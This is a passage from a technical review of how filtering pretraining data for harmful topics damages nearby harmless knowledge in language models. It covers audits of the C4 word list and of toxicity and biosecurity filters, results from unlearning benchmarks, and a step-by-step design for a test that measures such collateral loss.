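| Unfiltered, with note | 6% | 6% | 94% |
| Filtered, with note | 8% | 8% | 92% |

The filtered model misses half as many dangers as the unfiltered model, but it also flags half of the harmless advice, and its balanced accuracy is 15 points lower. On a test with only harmful items, filtering would appear to have improved safety. With the note, the gap shrinks to 2 points. The filtered model can apply the facts when it has them, so most of its loss is missing knowledge, and a developer could give it a reference on medicines to consult. If the gap had stayed near 15 points, a reference would not help much, and the developer would have to reconsider the filter or train the model on more examples of harmful and harmless advice.

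The gap could also shrink because the notes make the test too easy. The unfiltered model scores 94% with them, which leaves little room for a difference. Harder items, in which the model has to combine two facts or notice that a cold remedy contains paracetamol, would show whether the filtered model's judgement is intact. A third version of the test, with an equally long note about unrelated medicines, would show whether the improvement comes from the facts or just from the extra medical text.

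## Audits of removed text and developers' own reports

Researchers can learn something about a filter by examining the text it removes, without training any models. Developers also publish short descriptions of their own filters. The first detailed audits date from 2021 and concern filters for offensive language. The near domain for those filters is harmless text that shares words with abuse, much of it by or about minority groups.

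### What a list of banned words removed from C4

The makers of C4, the set of web pages that Longpre and colleagues later filtered for toxicity, removed every page containing any word from a public list of sexual terms and slurs. The list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without this filter.

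The list removed 7.6% of pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word, so a rule that removes a page for a single word removes long pages more often, whatever their subject. A developer who reports only the share of documents removed can therefore greatly understate the share of text removed.

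The researchers took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and sorted them by computer into 50 clusters based on vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. The list was aimed at obscenity but evidently removed a lot of text on other subjects, though not all of that text was harmless, since a cluster about politics can include abusive pages.

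Sexual orientations were more strongly associated with removal than the other identities the researchers checked. They read a sample of 50 removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. These shares are rough because the sample is small.

Dodge and colleagues also estimated whose writing the list removed. They used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets, that estimates which variety of English a text is most likely written in.

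| Most likely variety of English | Pages removed by the list | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

Without the list, African American English would have made up about 0.11% of the corpus instead of 0.07%. The list made the shortage worse, but most of it came from the original web snapshot or the other cleaning steps. The dialect estimates are uncertain because the model was trained on tweets and may misclassify any informal page with a lot of swearing as African American English.

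The audit measures how removal rates differ by group, which the overall figure of 7.6% does not show. It does not measure what a model fails to learn as a result. Dodge and colleagues expected models to perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they did not train any to check. Under Lu and Zhang's formula, removing 42% of a kind of text reduces a model's exposure to it by about 0.8 doublings, compared with 0.09 for removing 6.2%. Converting this into a rise in loss also requires knowing how quickly the model improves on that kind of text as it sees more, which can't be measured without training models.

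### Loss on text by and about minority groups

Two other studies from 2021 measured the effect on models. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used four methods to make GPT-2, an already trained model, less toxic. One method trained the model further on harmless comments, and the other three steered or screened its output during generation. None of them filtered the pretraining data, so this evidence about filtering is indirect.

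They compared the models' perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, on their equivalents in African American English, and on tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With one steering method, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on the minority-identity tweets. Loss rose by 0.74 and 1.46 respectively, so the damage was about twice as large on the minority-identity tweets.

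The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American tweets as on the White-aligned ones. With another steering method at its strongest setting, the ratio was almost 400. Because the tweets came in equivalent pairs, a difference in subject cannot explain the gap.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled examples behind all four methods. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments are also aimed at minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the names of these groups as signs of toxicity. A pretraining filter trained on similar labels would make the same mistakes.

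In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective, a toxicity classifier. They then measured loss on Wikipedia articles and on held-out C4 text grouped by toxicity score. The table shows the change in loss from the unfiltered model, along with the result for a smaller unfiltered model.

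| Model | Documents kept | Least toxic text (below 0.1) | Most toxic text (0.5 or above) | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove above 0.2 | 85% | +0.03 | +0.54 | +0.06 |
| Remove above 0.1 | 57% | +0.02 | +0.66 | +0.10 |
| Remove above 0.05 | 22% | +0.17 | +0.90 | +0.27 |
| No filter, 417 million parameters | 100% | +0.25 | +0.29 | +0.32 |

This is an early measurement of loss at different distances from the filtered topic. The smaller model in the last row is weaker in general, and its loss is higher by a similar amount on all the text. The strictest filter raised the loss five times as much on the most toxic text as on the least toxic. Yet these two models had about the same overall loss on C4, so that figure alone could not show whether a model was weaker in general or only in a specific area.

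The strictest filter also clearly damaged general performance, lowering accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word test, from 50.1% to 34.9%. Hardly any developer would accept that drop, but a developer might well have judged a milder filter harmless. With the threshold at 0.1, the filter discarded 43% of the documents and raised the loss on the least toxic text by only 0.02.

Welbl and colleagues also measured loss on harmless text about particular groups. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for the sentences about actresses. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest of the ethnic groups to predict, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but their loss rose the most after filtering. On tweets, the loss rose more for African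 American English than for White-aligned English. The paper shows these increases only in a chart, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

They also warn that a small rise in loss does not prove that little harm was done, and they give a mathematical reason. Consider a filter that screens a finished model's output and accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε. Screening can then reduce the probability of a text to no less than ε times its original value, so for a text of n tokens

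rise in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

If the filter rejects 99 out of 100 passages about actresses, and each passage is 50 tokens long, the model's loss on those passages rises by at most 0.09 per token. The model would almost never write about actresses, but its average loss would barely change. The formula does not cover pretraining filters, although Welbl and colleagues argue that the same concern applies to them. Evaluators therefore need to measure loss on a subject and also test whether the model can still produce useful text about it.

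### Different filters remove different text

We can learn little about one filter from an audit of another. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to five samples of web pages from 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. They found the names of people in the text, looked up each person's gender and origin in a public database, and counted how many mentions each filter removed.

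| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| List of hate terms | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
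| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The first five filters, which target harmful text, generally removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Still, C4's word list, the harshest of the five, lowered women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%. Some of this removal was intended, since the most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. The last two filters, which select for quality, removed far more text and affected men more. An audit that compared only the raw web with the finished corpus could not separate these opposite effects.

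C4's word list also did less damage here than it did to C4, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed single sentences, while C4's makers removed whole pages.

The classifiers often flagged different sentences as harmful. The profanity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. Two developers who both say they removed toxic text may therefore have removed largely different sentences.

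O'Brien and colleagues report numbers that serve as a partial audit of filters against biological weapons. Their list of suspect terms flagged 9.36% of the documents in the last phase of training, and their classifier confirmed 4.96% of all documents in that phase as dangerous. The strong filter removed everything the list flagged, so 47% of what it removed in this phase was harmless according to the classifier. The true share may be higher, because the team preferred to filter too much rather than too little.

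These figures are shares of documents, and the C4 audit suggests that the shares of text may be larger. Long documents are more likely to contain two suspect terms, so a rule that requires two may have removed a disproportionate number of long scientific papers and book chapters.

O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code but withheld the removed text out of caution about its content. Because most of their data came from a public web corpus, other researchers could in principle repeat the filtering and have biologists read a sample of the removed documents. This would show which harmless subjects the filter affected, but not whether the model learned those subjects from other documents.

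### What developers publish about their filters

Outside researchers can rarely audit a commercial model's filter, because they have neither the removed text nor the data that remained. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open. Some earlier projects, including C4, released both filtered and unfiltered data. More recent reports usually describe filtering in a sentence or two, and the reports on ten of the surveyed models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, do not mention a filter for harmful text. In its report on the Gemma models, Google writes that it used heuristics and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content", without separating the two aims.

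Filters for weapons knowledge were no better documented in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues looked at documents in which frontier developers mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. None gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had judged the result. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the data for its open-weights model by reusing an earlier filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material.

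Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright risk. Developers can also justify keeping details of the filter secret on safety grounds, since a detailed description might show which dangerous documents it misses. These reasons don't apply to near-domain scores, because a developer could publish how well two models answer questions on food safety or veterinary medicine without revealing any training data.

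In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro to carry out cyberattacks (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). According to *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the environments used for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

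| Developer | What it removed | Effect on the filtered topic | Effect on the near domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, open-weights model, 2025 | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | No precise figure | No precise figure |
| Anthropic, Google and Meta, released models, 2025 | Harmful content | No precise figure | No precise figure |
| Anthropic, research models, 2025 | Text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% | "No significant drop" in natural science |
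| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Cybersecurity data | Score fell from 90.5% to 81% | General programming preserved, according to the company |

Moonshot's figures go further than the 2025 documents because they compare versions of a released model with and without the measures. But they combine the effect of filtering text with that of removing practice tasks, and they cover only the ability that Moonshot wanted to reduce. The near domain here includes fixing insecure code and checking a network's settings. A claim about programming in general is no better evidence about these skills than an MMLU average is about biology.

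Some of the measured fall is collateral loss, because defenders also need to find vulnerabilities. InternetUA reports that Moonshot defends open-weight models partly because they let more organisations check their own software, yet the filtered model failed on 19% of the company's test, compared with 9.5% for the other version. Moonshot has both versions, so it could test them on defensive tasks without training another model.

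### Textbook questions and practical tasks

Developers have said more about the capabilities lost to filtering in informal statements than in formal reports, although the informal statements are harder to check. In 2026, an Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse explained publicly why the company did not think filtering was the right approach for chemical and biological weapons. The employee said that removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do. Making models unhelpful for weapons work would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful for science. This was a judgement about the trade-off rather than a proven limit, since the employee also said that more research might have brought more progress.

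The statement is compatible with the numbers in Anthropic's 2025 study, although that study's more positive account seems to contradict it. The filter that Chen and colleagues chose left the model with two thirds of its margin over random guessing on hazardous questions, and their more aggressive filters damaged its performance in science. In both accounts, a narrow filter does little harm but leaves much of the dangerous knowledge, while a broad filter removes more dangerous and more useful knowledge.

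A researcher who had trained filtered models replied that the statement left out details needed to judge it, including how much harmless biology knowledge the models lost compared with an unfiltered model, whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with other biology text, and whether it had run full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. In the researcher's own experiments, replacing the removed documents with general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

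The same researcher asked whether the evidence came from textbook-style tests such as MMLU or from practical tasks built by experts. The answer could explain much of the disagreement. Textbook tests mostly cover widely repeated facts, which tend to survive filtering. A practical task might require a model to identify the most likely reason a cell culture turned cloudy overnight, given what the technician did, and to recommend the next step. The relevant details appear mostly in lab manuals and specialist papers, which a biology filter is more likely to remove. Textbook tests could therefore understate how much a filter reduces a model's usefulness to working scientists.

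A practical test can mislead in the other direction, because it depends on more than knowledge. A strong model that has lost many facts may still do well by working out the cause from general principles or looking it up with a search tool. This could also make a filter against dangerous knowledge look ineffective, and the Anthropic employee expected the problem to grow as models do more of their own research.

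The effect of filtering is hard to judge from a released model alone, as OpenAI's open-weights model shows. One safety researcher observed that its biology scores did not look much lower than expected, even on a test of practical virology problems, where a filter against hazardous biology ought to have an effect. The researcher guessed that the filter had done very little, but put the chance of a large effect at about 40%. Without an unfiltered version of the same model, it is unclear whether the filter removed too little to matter or the model would otherwise have scored higher. A biologist in the same discussion added that even expert-built tests miss skills that people rarely write down, such as how to hold a pipette without contaminating a sample. Filtering text can hardly remove those skills from a model, since the text barely contains them.

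## How to build a test that detects the loss

A test for collateral loss needs to score harmless knowledge separately according to how closely it relates to the filtered topic. Researchers have built such tests for unlearning, which removes knowledge from a finished model by training it further. Their results indicate which designs reveal damage, although unlearning causes some damage that filtering would not.

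### Neighbour tests in unlearning research

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the WMDP hazard questions and an early version of an unlearning method now called RMU, which changes a model's internal activations on hazardous text and keeps those on ordinary text close to their original values. The researchers used it to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from two open models, and scored the neighbouring MMLU subjects separately. The table gives accuracy before and after unlearning, in percent.

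| MMLU questions | Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | Yi, 34 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |

Zephyr lost only 1.5 points overall and got one fewer of the 144 college biology questions right, but its virology score fell to the level of guessing. Virology has only 166 questions, so even a loss that large lowers the overall score by just 0.35 points. The effect on related subjects depended on which subject was removed. When Li, Pan and colleagues removed law from Zephyr instead, its score on jurisprudence, which they had wanted to preserve, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. This was a larger drop than on the law questions they had targeted. Removing physics lowered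 the mathematics score by only 1.1 points.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested neighbouring knowledge at several distances from what was removed. The researchers taught models facts about 200 invented authors, made them forget some of those authors, and then tested them on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world. With one forgetting method, scores fell sharply for the remaining invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for world facts.

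Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, repeated the experiment with many different targets. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made models unlearn 100 different sets of 50 passages. In all six combinations of model and method, perplexity rose most on the passages themselves, less on other passages about the same topic, and least on other topics. In one combination with a very harsh method, it rose 5.2-fold, 3.8-fold and 2.4-fold respectively. *GONE* (2026) and *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern for individual questions by measuring how close retained items were to the removed ones inside the model. In *GONE*, the probability of a correct answer differed by 10% between the closest and the most distant quarter of retained facts. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, the closer items changed more after unlearning.

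Many unlearning studies would not detect such damage. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers and found that 82% of them use one set of questions on the removed knowledge and another on the knowledge to keep. In popular benchmarks, the two sets are largely unrelated. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on harmless questions written around keywords from the removed text, such as how virology relates to other sciences. After RMU, the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%, but 46% of its answers to these questions received the lowest possible grade, compared with none before. The researchers also trained a program to search for questions that the model would fail, and 99% of the model's answers to those received the lowest grade. The 99% is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the search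 kept only questions that the model had already failed.

These results only partly apply to filtering. Unlearning trains a working model away from what it has learned and can leave it producing gibberish, even on unrelated subjects. Filtering only withholds text, and when other text replaces it, the model usually does as well as an unfiltered one in the far domain, or slightly better. An unlearned model also starts from the original model's weights, whereas filtered and unfiltered models are trained separately, so they differ more by chance.

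The standard of success differs too. Maini, Feng and colleagues judge forgetting by comparison with a model that was not trained on data about the authors, as unlearning researchers often do. A filtered model was likewise not trained on the removed data, so this standard would treat any harmless knowledge it failed to learn as correctly absent. A test of filtering has to compare the filtered model with the unfiltered one.

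### Step 1: define distance

Suppose a team filters medicine, meaning the diagnosis and treatment of illness, out of its training data. It wants to know how much ability the model loses in human physiology, general biology, chemistry and law. It also needs questions on medicine, to see how much the filter removed. The test items in each subject form a *distance band*, meaning they are at a similar distance from the filtered topic. All numbers in this example are invented.

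The team could measure distance in four ways. The simplest is an expert taxonomy, in which specialists rank subjects by how much they share with medicine. The ranking is easy to understand, and the team can fix it before training. But experts may disagree about the boundary (Rathi and Radford counted physiology as part of medicine), and a ranking does not show whether chemistry is slightly or much further away than biology. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) relied less on expert judgement in *RWKU*. They made models forget 200 famous people and used the links on each person's Wikipedia page to find related people and things, which gave them 11,379 questions about these neighbours.

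Text-embedding similarity is more fine-grained. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. For a question with vector u and the average medical text with vector v,

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Its weakness is that it reflects wording and style as well as shared knowledge. Su and colleagues used only the average vectors of two sets of passages to predict how much damage unlearning one set would do to the other. The rank correlation between predicted and actual damage ranged from 0.35 to 0.60, depending on the unlearning method. Adding other features, such as text length and vocabulary variety, raised the lowest correlation from 0.35 to 0.56.

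Similarity scores can also show whether a test contains any close neighbours. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) compared questions about papers to forget with questions about other papers to keep. The highest similarity for each paper to forget averaged about 0.53, and none reached 0.8. The study presents this as evidence that the sets do not overlap, which helps avoid leaks, but it also means the test has few items in the similarity range where collateral loss is most likely.

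A third possibility is to sort questions by the filter classifier's own score, which takes very little compute but makes the test circular. If the classifier mistakes veterinary text for medicine, the filter removes that text and the model gets worse at veterinary questions. The same classifier would then put those questions in the medicine band, where the team would count the loss as a success. A classifier trained on long documents may also score short questions unreliably.

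Finally, the team can search the unfiltered corpus for documents that support the answer to each question and calculate the share that the filter removed. This measures the cause of the loss most directly, but it requires access to the corpus and a lot of searching. The share is rough for any single question. With three supporting documents, about the average that Mohri and colleagues found for college biology questions, it can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The measure also ignores what a model learns from related text that never states the answer.

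The four measures can disagree about the same question.

| Question | Expert taxonomy | Embedding similarity to medicine | Filter's score | Supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which hormone makes the kidneys retain more water? | Physiology | 0.61 | 0.55 | 50% |
| Which gas does yeast release in bread dough? | General biology | 0.24 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Does barium sulfate dissolve in water? | Chemistry | 0.27 | 0.08 | 35% |
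| What must a patient prove to win a negligence claim against a surgeon? | Law | 0.57 | 0.42 | 40% |

Many pages that answer the barium question are about X-ray examinations in which patients swallow the compound, though the question looks like ordinary chemistry. Only the search for supporting documents reveals this. The negligence question is about law, but including it in a far-domain band would be misleading.

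It makes sense to have experts decide which questions are harmless and which subject each belongs to, and then check the bands against the share of documents removed. This avoids the circularity, because a veterinary question remains harmless however much of its supporting text the filter removed. Questions like the one on negligence can go into a separate mixed group.

### Step 2: write and select the items

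The team can take questions from exams, textbooks and reference works, or have a language model write them from harmless source texts and ask specialists to check them. Half the questions in each band should test facts that few documents in the unfiltered corpus support, because common textbook facts tend to survive filtering. Each question should belong to only one band, and every model should answer the same questions, as in Maiwald and colleagues' protein tests.

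The team should decide which questions to exclude by their subject. Ko and colleagues dropped any question that the removed text could help to answer, since they counted that loss as intended. Together with a check for badly formed questions, this reduced 1,000 candidates for the RMU test to 105. For a filter, the same rule would discard much of the evidence, because harmless facts in removed documents are a large part of the collateral loss. The team should therefore exclude questions about diagnosis or treatment, but keep one about the kidneys even if every page that answers it is medical.

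The bands should be equally difficult for the unfiltered model. If it scored 90% in law and 35% in physiology, the same fall in points would mean different things in the two bands. The team therefore chooses items so that the model scores about 60% in each.

Using the unfiltered model from the comparison to choose the items would create a false loss. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that a particular model answered correctly, which is a reasonable way to check that it knows the facts to be forgotten. But an unfiltered model that knows 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest would get about 55% right, and more than a quarter of those correct answers would be lucky guesses. An equally knowledgeable model from another training run would score only about 80% on the questions the first model got right, because it would guess differently. If the second model were the filtered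 one, the team would report a 20-point loss that does not exist. Selecting for a 60% average is less extreme but has the same bias. Choosing the items with an additional unfiltered run, a pilot model that is left out of the comparison, avoids the problem.

The team should also check whether test questions appear in the training data. If the filter removes a web page containing the exact questions and answers, the filtered model loses memorised answers as well as knowledge. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), which compares ways of selecting training text, flagged 161 of 36,934 test items because they shared a sequence of 13 words or word pieces with the corpus. Removing these items changed the measured advantage of one selection method by at most 0.05 points. The effect could be larger for medical filtering, since quiz pages on physiology are likely to resemble medical text.

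The people who tune the filter should not see the final test items. Thaker and colleagues describe an unlearning method whose classifier appeared to separate hazardous questions from harmless ones perfectly, but it had learned to detect the word "college" in the line that introduced many of the harmless questions. Without that line, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they reused their science questions. The team can give the filter's developers 200 practice items per band and have someone else hold the test items until the filter is finalized.

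### Step 3: score the items in several formats

Different formats measure different parts of an ability. For physiology, the team could use the following.

| Format | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average loss on "antidiuretic hormone" as the answer to the kidney question | Registers small changes, even in weak models |
| Cloze | Whether that answer gets a higher probability than "insulin", "adrenaline" or "thyroxine" | Shows whether the change in loss affects the choice of answer |
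| Free response | An explanation of why drinking alcohol makes people urinate more | Tests recall when there are no options |
| Practical task | Finding two swapped labels in the results of a class experiment on fluid balance | Tests whether the model can combine several facts |

For small models, the team should start by measuring loss on the correct answers, as Glarou and Jaggi did. It should also measure loss on the wrong answers, to see whether filtering has made all physiological terms less likely.

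Free responses need separate grades for fluency and correctness. When Rathi and Radford had a language model grade answers to health questions, their token-filtered models were four times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered one, but ten times less correct. A single grade for quality would have hidden this difference. The graders should not know which model wrote an answer, and a physiologist should check a sample of the grades.

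A model may also know more than its answers in one format show. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that simple classifiers trained on a model's activations chose the right answer more often than the model did. The difference was only 0.2 points on MMLU's science and mathematics questions, so this is probably a minor problem for ordinary exams. Still, if the filtered model did badly only on multiple-choice questions, it might have trouble with the format rather than with physiology.

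One check that takes little effort comes from Thaker and colleagues, who replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2". The original model's score generally rose, because the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, the score fell by 28%, because RMU had trained the model to respond badly to such terms. Filtering involves no such training, so the effect should be smaller, but a model that has rarely seen a medical term might still choose it or make another mistake because of it. The team can replace a wrong answer with a drug name in some of its law and chemistry questions and see whether the filtered model does worse than on the originals.

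### Step 4: choose the number of items

The number of questions depends on the smallest loss the team wants to detect, which here is a fall of 4 points in any band. If the filtered and unfiltered models disagree on 20% of them, the test needs about 1,000 questions per band, or 5,000 in total.

Unlearning benchmarks are often much smaller. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) uses TOFU, which it reports has 400 questions on the invented authors the model should still remember, 100 on real authors and 117 on world facts. At the same rate of disagreement, the two smaller sets could reliably detect only drops of about 12 points or more. That may be enough for harsh unlearning methods, but a filter could do considerable damage while causing a smaller drop.

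Practical tasks take longer to write and grade, so the team may manage only 100 per band. It can get more information from each task by grading individual steps, as long as the standard error accounts for correlation between steps in the same task.

### Step 5: add controls and repeated runs

The random-removal control separates the effect of removing a particular topic from the effect of removing data in general. It should lose as many tokens as the filtered corpus, not just as many documents. If the team repeats documents to replace the text removed from the filtered corpus, it should do the same for the control.

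*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tried to filter out fine-tuning examples that would make models misbehave, shows why a control must remove as much data as the filter. An early control removed about twice as many examples as the filter, so a comparison could not separate the effect of which examples were removed from the effect of how many. The researchers then deleted 244 of 1,000 examples at random, the same number the filter removed. The filter reduced misbehaviour more than random deletion on two models but less on GPT-4.1. Without the matched control, they might have credited the filter with an effect on all three.

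A positive control is a model with known damage that the test should detect. Rosser and Lee used one in a study of why filtering fine-tuning data often fails to change a model's habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For most habits, removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible did no more than removing 10% at random. To check that their methods could work, they mixed 6,000 harmless examples with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which were known to make a model misbehave more widely. A model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 random examples reduced this to 13.9%, and removing the 6,000 that a language model rated most harmful reduced it to zero. This makes it unlikely that filtering failed to change most habits simply because the methods never work.

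In the medical example, the team could delete a random half of the physiology documents from an otherwise unfiltered corpus and train a model on the rest. If this model's physiology score doesn't fall on the test, finding no fall for the filtered model is not reassuring. The deliberate damage should be moderate, since a test that detects a complete loss may still miss a partial one. Another positive control, which takes less compute, is to apply light unlearning of some physiology to the finished unfiltered model. But this causes a different kind of damage than filtering does, so it is more useful for checking the test questions than for simulating a filter.

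The team also needs several runs of each main model. Suppose scores from separate runs on the same data have a standard deviation of 1 point in each band. With 1,000 items, the test could then reliably detect a fall of 5.6 points using one matched pair of models, or 4.6 points using three models on each side. Detecting the original target of 4 points would take more items or more runs. The complete design has three unfiltered, three filtered and three random-removal models, plus the pilot model and the positive control.

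### Step 6: plot the damage against distance

For each band, the team subtracts the filtered models' average score from the unfiltered models' average. If the random-removal models also score lower than the unfiltered ones, the team reports that drop too. The team then plots the drops in order of distance from the filtered topic, which gives a damage curve.

The near-to-target damage ratio summarises the part of the curve closest to the topic:

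damage ratio = fall in the nearest harmless band / fall on the filtered topic

A ratio of 0 means that the filter did no damage to the nearest band, 1 means that it did as much damage there as on the topic itself, and a higher value means that it did more. Su and colleagues use the same idea with loss instead of accuracy, and their results show that the two versions are not interchangeable. For one model and method, the ratio based on the rise in loss was about 0.78 for passages on the same topic and 0.52 for other topics, but the ratio based on accuracy was only 0.39 and 0.31. A report should therefore always state the measure and should not compare ratios from studies that used different measures.

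The table gives three possible results for the medical filter, as falls in points from an unfiltered score of 60% in every band.

| Band | Steep curve | Gradual curve | Flat curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (filtered topic) | 28 | 28 | 6 |
| Physiology | 6 | 20 | 5 |
| General biology | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| Chemistry | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Law | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Damage ratio | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

A developer would hope for this steep curve. The filter removed 80% of the model's margin over guessing in medicine, but only 17% in physiology. With three filtered and three unfiltered runs, the standard error of each fall is about 1.6 points, so the loss in physiology is real. The 1-point fall in biology could be chance, but the true loss could be as large as 3.6 points. The developer might accept this result or add some physiology text to the corpus.

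With the gradual curve, the filter works equally well on medicine but removes more than half of the model's margin in physiology and a third in general biology. It also damages chemistry but not law. Together, these losses in biology and chemistry would lower the MMLU average by only half a point. The developer should try a more precise classifier or a higher threshold, or replace the removed documents with harmless biology, and then rerun the test with new items.

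The flat curve has the highest damage ratio, but law scores fell as much as physiology scores, so closeness to medicine cannot explain the loss. If the random-removal models also fell by about 5 points, the likely cause is the amount of text removed, and the filter has had little effect specific to medicine. If they did not fall, the filtering process may have damaged the corpus in some other way, for example by leaving gaps in sentences on every subject.

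The flat case also shows why the ratio needs error bars. With a standard error of 1.6 points on each fall, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.10 to 0.33 for the steep curve, 0.57 to 0.85 for the gradual one, and 0.14 to 1.53 for the flat one. When the fall on the filtered topic is small, dividing by it gives a nearly meaningless ratio, so the team should report only the falls.

If a developer insists on one number for all the harmless bands, a harmonic mean hides a very low score less than an ordinary average does. Maini, Feng and colleagues use it to combine nine scores for this reason. For instance, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.48.

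### Cost

The team cannot feasibly do eleven pretraining runs with a large model, but it could do all of them with models of about a billion parameters. It could then train a single matched pair at the final size and use the small runs to estimate how much scores vary by chance. The large pair is still necessary because larger models probably lose rarer knowledge. The small runs would reveal an imprecise filter before the developer pays for a large run.

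Questions are expensive too. WMDP's 4,157 questions cost more than $200,000, or about $48 each. At that price, 5,000 questions would cost $240,000, about half of the compute contract for *Deep Ignorance*. Exam-style questions on physiology or law should be much cheaper than expert questions on weapons, and the same questions can test many filters if they do not leak. Jin and colleagues reduced the work by having GPT-4 write questions from Wikipedia passages. They then screened the questions automatically and checked those about people the model was meant to forget by hand.

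A team with little money can skip pretraining and test matched pairs of models that others have released, such as those from *Deep Ignorance*. The team would then have no random-removal control.

### Disputed bands and many comparisons

A developer could make a filter look better by choosing convenient bands. For Zephyr after unlearning, the damage ratio is 0.81 if virology counts as the nearest harmless subject, but 0.02 if college biology does. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because virology is closer to the removed knowledge but some of its questions may cover material the developers wanted to remove.

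The team can limit this freedom by publishing its bands before training the filtered model and publishing the models' answers to individual questions afterwards, so that others can regroup the questions. As a further check, the team can plot damage against the share of supporting documents removed, without any bands. If the damage is similar for questions that lost 5% and 50% of their documents, the apparent effect of distance probably has another cause.

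Four harmless bands and four formats give 16 comparisons. If the filter did no damage and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 56%. The team should name one main comparison in advance, such as cloze accuracy in physiology and general biology together, and treat the rest as supporting evidence. To draw a separate conclusion about each harmless band, it can lower the significance threshold to 1.25%. Detecting a 4-point fall then takes about 1,400 items per band instead of 1,000, before allowing for variation between runs.

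### Items that are themselves hazardous

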